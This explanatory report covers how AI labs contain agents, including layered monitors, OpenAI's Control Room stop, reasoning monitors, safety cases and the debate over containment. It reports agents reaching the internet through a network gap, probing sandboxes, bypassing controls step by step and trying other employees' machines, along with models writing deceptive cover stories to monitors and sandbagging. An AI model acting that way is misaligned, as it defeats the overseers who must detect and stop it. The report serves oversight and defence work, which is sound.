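In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes.

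This is a strong argument against relying on a sandbox whose software may contain unknown flaws, but a weaker one against withholding access from the agent. Even a more skilled agent can't use a database password stored outside its reach without first breaking into the system that holds it, so that system needs protection at least as strong as the sandbox.

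## Monitoring, emergency stops and safety cases

If a sandbox or a permission fails, somebody has to notice and stop the agent before it does much harm. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI had to stop an agent in training that had got through a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours later.

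Most of the delay therefore came after the monitor detected the problem. By mid-November, OpenAI had published accounts of its monitoring and of a new central system for stopping jobs.

### Layers of monitoring

OpenAI now monitors all *inference* (running a model to produce output) by its frontier models during research and when its staff use them for everyday work.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring in layers. The first layer is activation probes, which use little enough compute to score every token. A reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow in turn, and then people respond. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they can raise an alert or pause the job themselves.

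An investigative agent can do more than a reviewer that only reads a transcript. If the transcript mentions a connection to an outside machine, an agent with the right access could check the network records to see whether it happened. This takes time and computing power, so it makes sense only for cases flagged by layers that need less of both.

Some invented numbers show why a developer would want several layers. Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and each layer catches 95% of the harmful actions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. With one layer, staff would get about 100,000 alerts a day, of which 95 would be real. With three layers, each checking only what the previous one flagged, they would get about 96 alerts, few enough to investigate properly, and 86 of them would be real.

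But the three layers together miss 14 harmful actions, while a single layer misses five. The first layer matters most, because the later ones never check the actions it clears. The calculation also assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes. If they all wrongly flag the same harmless actions, many more false alarms will reach the staff than calculated.

Monitoring also takes computing power away from other work. If monitoring an agent took 20% as much computing power as running it, a company with a fixed number of chips would have to run about 17% fewer agents (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17). The company could avoid most of this reduction by monitoring only a sample of runs, but it would get no warning of trouble in the others.

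OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has red teams try to beat the system. Tests on recorded incidents show only whether the monitors would catch problems the company already knows about. An audit can find new problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If one transcript in a million contained a serious problem that the monitors had missed, a random audit of 10,000 transcripts would have a 99% chance of finding no such transcript. Simulated attacks can supply many examples of a rare event, but only if someone has thought of that kind of event.

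### Why a monitor should read the whole run

Many controls check one action at a time, and OpenAI's long-running model bypassed one of them through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI now also considers what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to.

The same problem can arise without any attempt to evade a check. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its cloud-computing bill. The agent turns off an alert that goes off every night, cuts the retention period for backups from 90 days to one, and deletes a database that nobody has opened for months. Administrators routinely do each of these things. But if the company uses that database only for its annual accounts, it may discover next spring that it has lost both the original and every backup.

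A monitor that reads the whole run can detect that the agent is about to destroy the last copy of the data, whereas the delete command alone doesn't show that the backups will soon be gone. The monitor can also compare the agent's actions with the original request, which was about saving money and gave no permission to lose data.

Reading the whole run also lets a monitor add up weak evidence. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is heading for serious trouble, and that each suspicious step is 1.5 times as likely in such a run as in a normal one. After n suspicious steps,

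odds of trouble = (1/999) × 1.5ⁿ.

One suspicious step raises the probability of trouble from 0.1% to 0.15%, which would hardly justify an interruption. Ten steps raise it to about 5%, and 20 steps to about 77%. In a real run the steps are related (an agent that opens one unexpected folder will probably open the next), so the evidence builds up more slowly. The monitor also has to count the ordinary steps that lower the probability, or nearly every long run would eventually look suspicious.

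OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards along these lines before it let staff use the long-running model again. The new monitor reads the run as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Relying on the user to recognise a real alarm is a weakness, because testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands approved most of the dangerous ones.

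To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

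The second case did no damage only because the command failed, so "low severity" seems too mild a rating. OpenAI also notes that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, but the test is still useful evidence that the monitor improved on the failures it was built to catch. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, though that access was limited, which would make circumvention less likely.

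### Stopping a job

An alert does not by itself stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads in the company's research infrastructure and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The emergency stop works by refusing to run the model for a job. An agent needs more model output to choose its next action, so its job keeps sending requests to the servers that run the model. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next makes a request, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. 凤凰网 reports that the 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permission checks. A server may therefore act on an old approval for a short time after the stop order. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

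Because the refusal happens at the inference servers, it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into the program that runs the experiment. Control Room also *fails closed*, meaning that the servers refuse requests if the system breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with. A model that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off its own output, but an ordinary fault in Control Room can also halt harmless research. The system covers all of OpenAI's research with frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system that already has its own way to withdraw a model.

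Stopping the output does not undo what the agent has done. A program it has already started may continue to run, and a message it has sent will still arrive. Control Room would also not affect a copy of the model running on someone else's computers.

### How much can happen before the stop?

The 35 seconds between the order to stop and the stop itself is the easiest delay to measure and probably the least important. Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes to reach staff, who then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real breach before the job has to pause. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about 180 actions before the alert arrived, another 180 while staff investigated, and three or four after the order to stop. A thousand such agents would take about 360,000 actions in the hour and 3,500 in the last 35 seconds. Making the stop immediate would shorten the whole delay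 by 1%, while halving the time to the alert would shorten it by about a quarter.

If OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system now alerts security staff and stops the job without waiting for a human decision. With detection as fast as in September, the agent would have had about 16 minutes in all, instead of more than two and a half hours. The rule suits clear events such as an outside connection, but staff will probably still have to judge less clear ones, because stopping every job at the first sign of trouble would make long research runs impractical.

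The harm an agent can do in 16 minutes depends more on whether anyone can reverse its actions than on how many it takes. For example, it can send a stolen password to a stranger in one action. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. An attack on a well-defended network usually takes many steps, which gives a monitor more time to catch it.

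A monitor can gain time by detecting an attempted breach before it succeeds. OpenAI's long-running model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox before it published its contest result. An alert after 30 minutes would have come in time to prevent this, provided that the monitor recognised that the model was looking for a way out. An agent that already knows of a weakness, or that finds a connection left open by mistake, would give no such warning. For irreversible actions, developers therefore have to rely on controls that block them in advance.

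### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI calls this property *monitorability* and evaluates it during training and before release. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

But this kind of monitor depends on the model's reasoning being complete and accurate. Mythos 5 misled one by describing real systems as part of a simulation, apparently without being explicitly aware of misleading anyone. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports worse behaviour in the companies' most advanced internal models. People familiar with the companies' internal debates say these models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story"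 to satisfy the monitor.

More capable models also reach complex conclusions while writing out less of their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read whether or not the model is being deceptive. A model may no longer need to write out what it used to find difficult, just as a person who is good at arithmetic writes down fewer steps.

Developers can make the problem worse by training against the monitor. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The training rewards both equally.

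If alarms become less frequent after further training, the model may be cheating less or mentioning it less often in its reasoning, and the developer may not be able to tell which from the alarms. Suppose that a model cheats in 200 runs and mentions it in half of them, which produces 100 alarms. After further training there are only 20. The model may now cheat in 40 runs and still mention it in half of them, or it may still cheat in 200 and mention it in only a tenth. To find out, the developer has to look for cheating in the finished work and in records of what the model did, without relying on the reasoning.

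OpenAI's account of its monitoring discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obscure their reasoning or evade the monitor. The obvious precaution is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. Some pressure to do either remains, however, if a developer runs several versions of the training and keeps the model that sets off the fewest alarms.

Activation probes help because they do not need the model to write anything down. They can be wrong too, and researchers have less experience using them to detect a model's intentions than to detect dangerous chemistry. Monitoring only actions would have worked better than monitoring reasoning in the case of Mythos 5, but worse in the case of the internal research model. A developer has good reason to use all of these detectors and to investigate when their results differ.

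### What a safety case contains

A developer that has isolation, monitors and an emergency stop must still decide whether they are good enough for a particular model. Companies in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, justify such decisions with a *safety case*. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes this as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper proposes that both AI companies and government regulators could use safety cases.

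A list of safeguards doesn't amount to a safety case, because it leaves the reader to guess how the safeguards add up to safety. Suppose a developer wants to show that the agents in a training run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. A very short version of the argument might look like this:

- The agents' code cannot reach the internet. The evidence is that a red team with full control of the host machines searched for a route for several weeks, and that engineers closed every route it found.
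- If an agent does get out, the monitors will detect it within 15 minutes. The evidence is their performance on simulated breaches that their designers had not seen.
- The system will then stop the job in under a minute. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.
- An agent could not do serious harm in that time. The evidence is a study of what agents with the same tools and hacking ability managed to do in 16 minutes on a simulated network.

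Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to challenge. The last claim looks the weakest, since one stolen password could make it false. A reviewer might ask the developer to keep all useful passwords away from the agents. The argument holds only for the stated context. If the developer gives the agents a new tool, or runs 10,000 of them instead of 100, some of the evidence may no longer apply.

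A safety case is harder to make for a training run, because the model changes during the run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. A model halfway through training is not yet the system the developer will deploy, and next month's version may be better at hacking than the one the red team used. A safety case for training therefore has to state how capable the model may become before the developer stops and tests again.

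On 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were still paused, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Investigations matter because an incident can disprove part of a safety case. For example, the September breach disproved any claim that the agents had no route to the internet.

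OpenAI aspires to full safety cases but doesn't claim to have achieved them. It thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Aircraft makers can learn from thousands of flights by nearly identical planes, whereas AI developers get much less experience with each model before they train a more capable one. The guidelines are still better than deciding informally, as long as somebody has the authority to reject the safety argument.

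### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The main safeguards change as the model moves through these stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
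| Staff use | Everyday work by employees, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Use by the public and by organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, partly because the models have not finished their safety training. 日本時事新聞 gives two further reasons for the strict controls at this stage. Research can involve far larger groups of agents than ordinary use, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves a huge number of actions that no person looks at individually.

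The move to staff use may be the most dangerous step, because it ends the model's isolation and gives it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability, for instance by checking whether it bypasses safety restrictions and by replaying past work from Codex, the company's programming agent. It also applies the same classifiers against hacking and biological weapons that will apply to public users. Employees who use Codex must by default use Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. Monitoring focuses particularly on attempts to send confidential data to unauthorised destinations.

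Before a release, OpenAI runs more tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews alerts from staff use for changes in the underlying model's behaviour. After the release, it uses both AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model itself, which may show up only when someone compares several accounts.

If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release. Under its rules, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. All of these people belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it, so outsiders depend on what the company discloses. OpenAI's policy is to investigate any safeguard failure, harmful or not, and to publish the incident where possible and appropriate. Any employee can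 propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

### The rule for Critical capability

The strictest published rule applies to models that are dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of threat. It needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

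On hacking, the framework also says that a model able to act on its own for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitors "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". If the company can no longer trust its monitors, it may be unable to measure the model's other dangers.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first test of this rule. In August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical at hacking, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and set out stronger safeguards.

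The rule appears to have had some effect. Its main weakness is that OpenAI writes the standard it must meet. A company under commercial pressure could end a halt by setting a standard that its existing safeguards nearly satisfy, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

The rule also applies only once a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI gave no model the Critical rating until after the Hugging Face attack, so the rule did not cover the internal model that was mainly responsible. That model could do real damage without being able to hack most well-protected systems. A model might also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly in tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Under the framework, evaluators should then either find a way to draw out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper estimate.

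### The dispute over whether containment can keep up

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that rapid advances in reasoning had made the models "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in internal tests.

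Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others doubt it and want AI companies to stop training new models. One researcher argued that models smarter than people would eventually trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

These accounts deserve attention because the people giving them know about models that outsiders cannot test. However, the sources are anonymous, and Mills does not report how many work at the companies or how many hold each view. "Difficult to contain" could also describe results that differ greatly in severity. A model that breaks out of a deliberately weakened sandbox in a test is a much smaller problem than one that gets through every layer of a training environment without setting off an alarm.

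The researcher's argument is most convincing for safeguards that depend on judgment. A sufficiently capable model might learn to write reasoning that no monitor would flag, or persuade a person to approve something dangerous. Neither ability would let it use a connection that does not exist. But a useful agent usually has some connections, and people need other connections to supervise it, so a developer can't rely only on removing them.

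Those who think the problem is fixable can point out that within four months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had rebuilt its isolation, extended its monitoring and created a central stop. The September breach supports both sides, because it happened in an environment that OpenAI had just strengthened, but the monitor caught it within minutes. The answer depends on whether defences can improve as quickly as the models do. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

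An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. Some employees doubt such assurances and fear that executives will put profits before safety.

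One proposal inside the companies is to keep the most capable models for internal use and sell only products built with them. This would prevent strangers from misusing the models directly, but would do much less to stop a model from misbehaving on its own initiative. As Anthropic pointed out in its reply, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for this, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Staff use also gives a model access to the company's own code and infrastructure, which it would not get from working for customers.

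Stopping all training would give developers time to improve the defences, but a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI has therefore proposed rules that several developers would follow together. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from the site ai-today.org, a developer would have to show at each new capability threshold that it had adequate safeguards before going further. *Perplexity*, which tracks how well a model predicts text, would be one measure of whether the model had reached a threshold.

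OpenAI wants the first check to cover monitorability. Before making a more capable model, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor the existing one. This check addresses the employees' strongest concern. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass.
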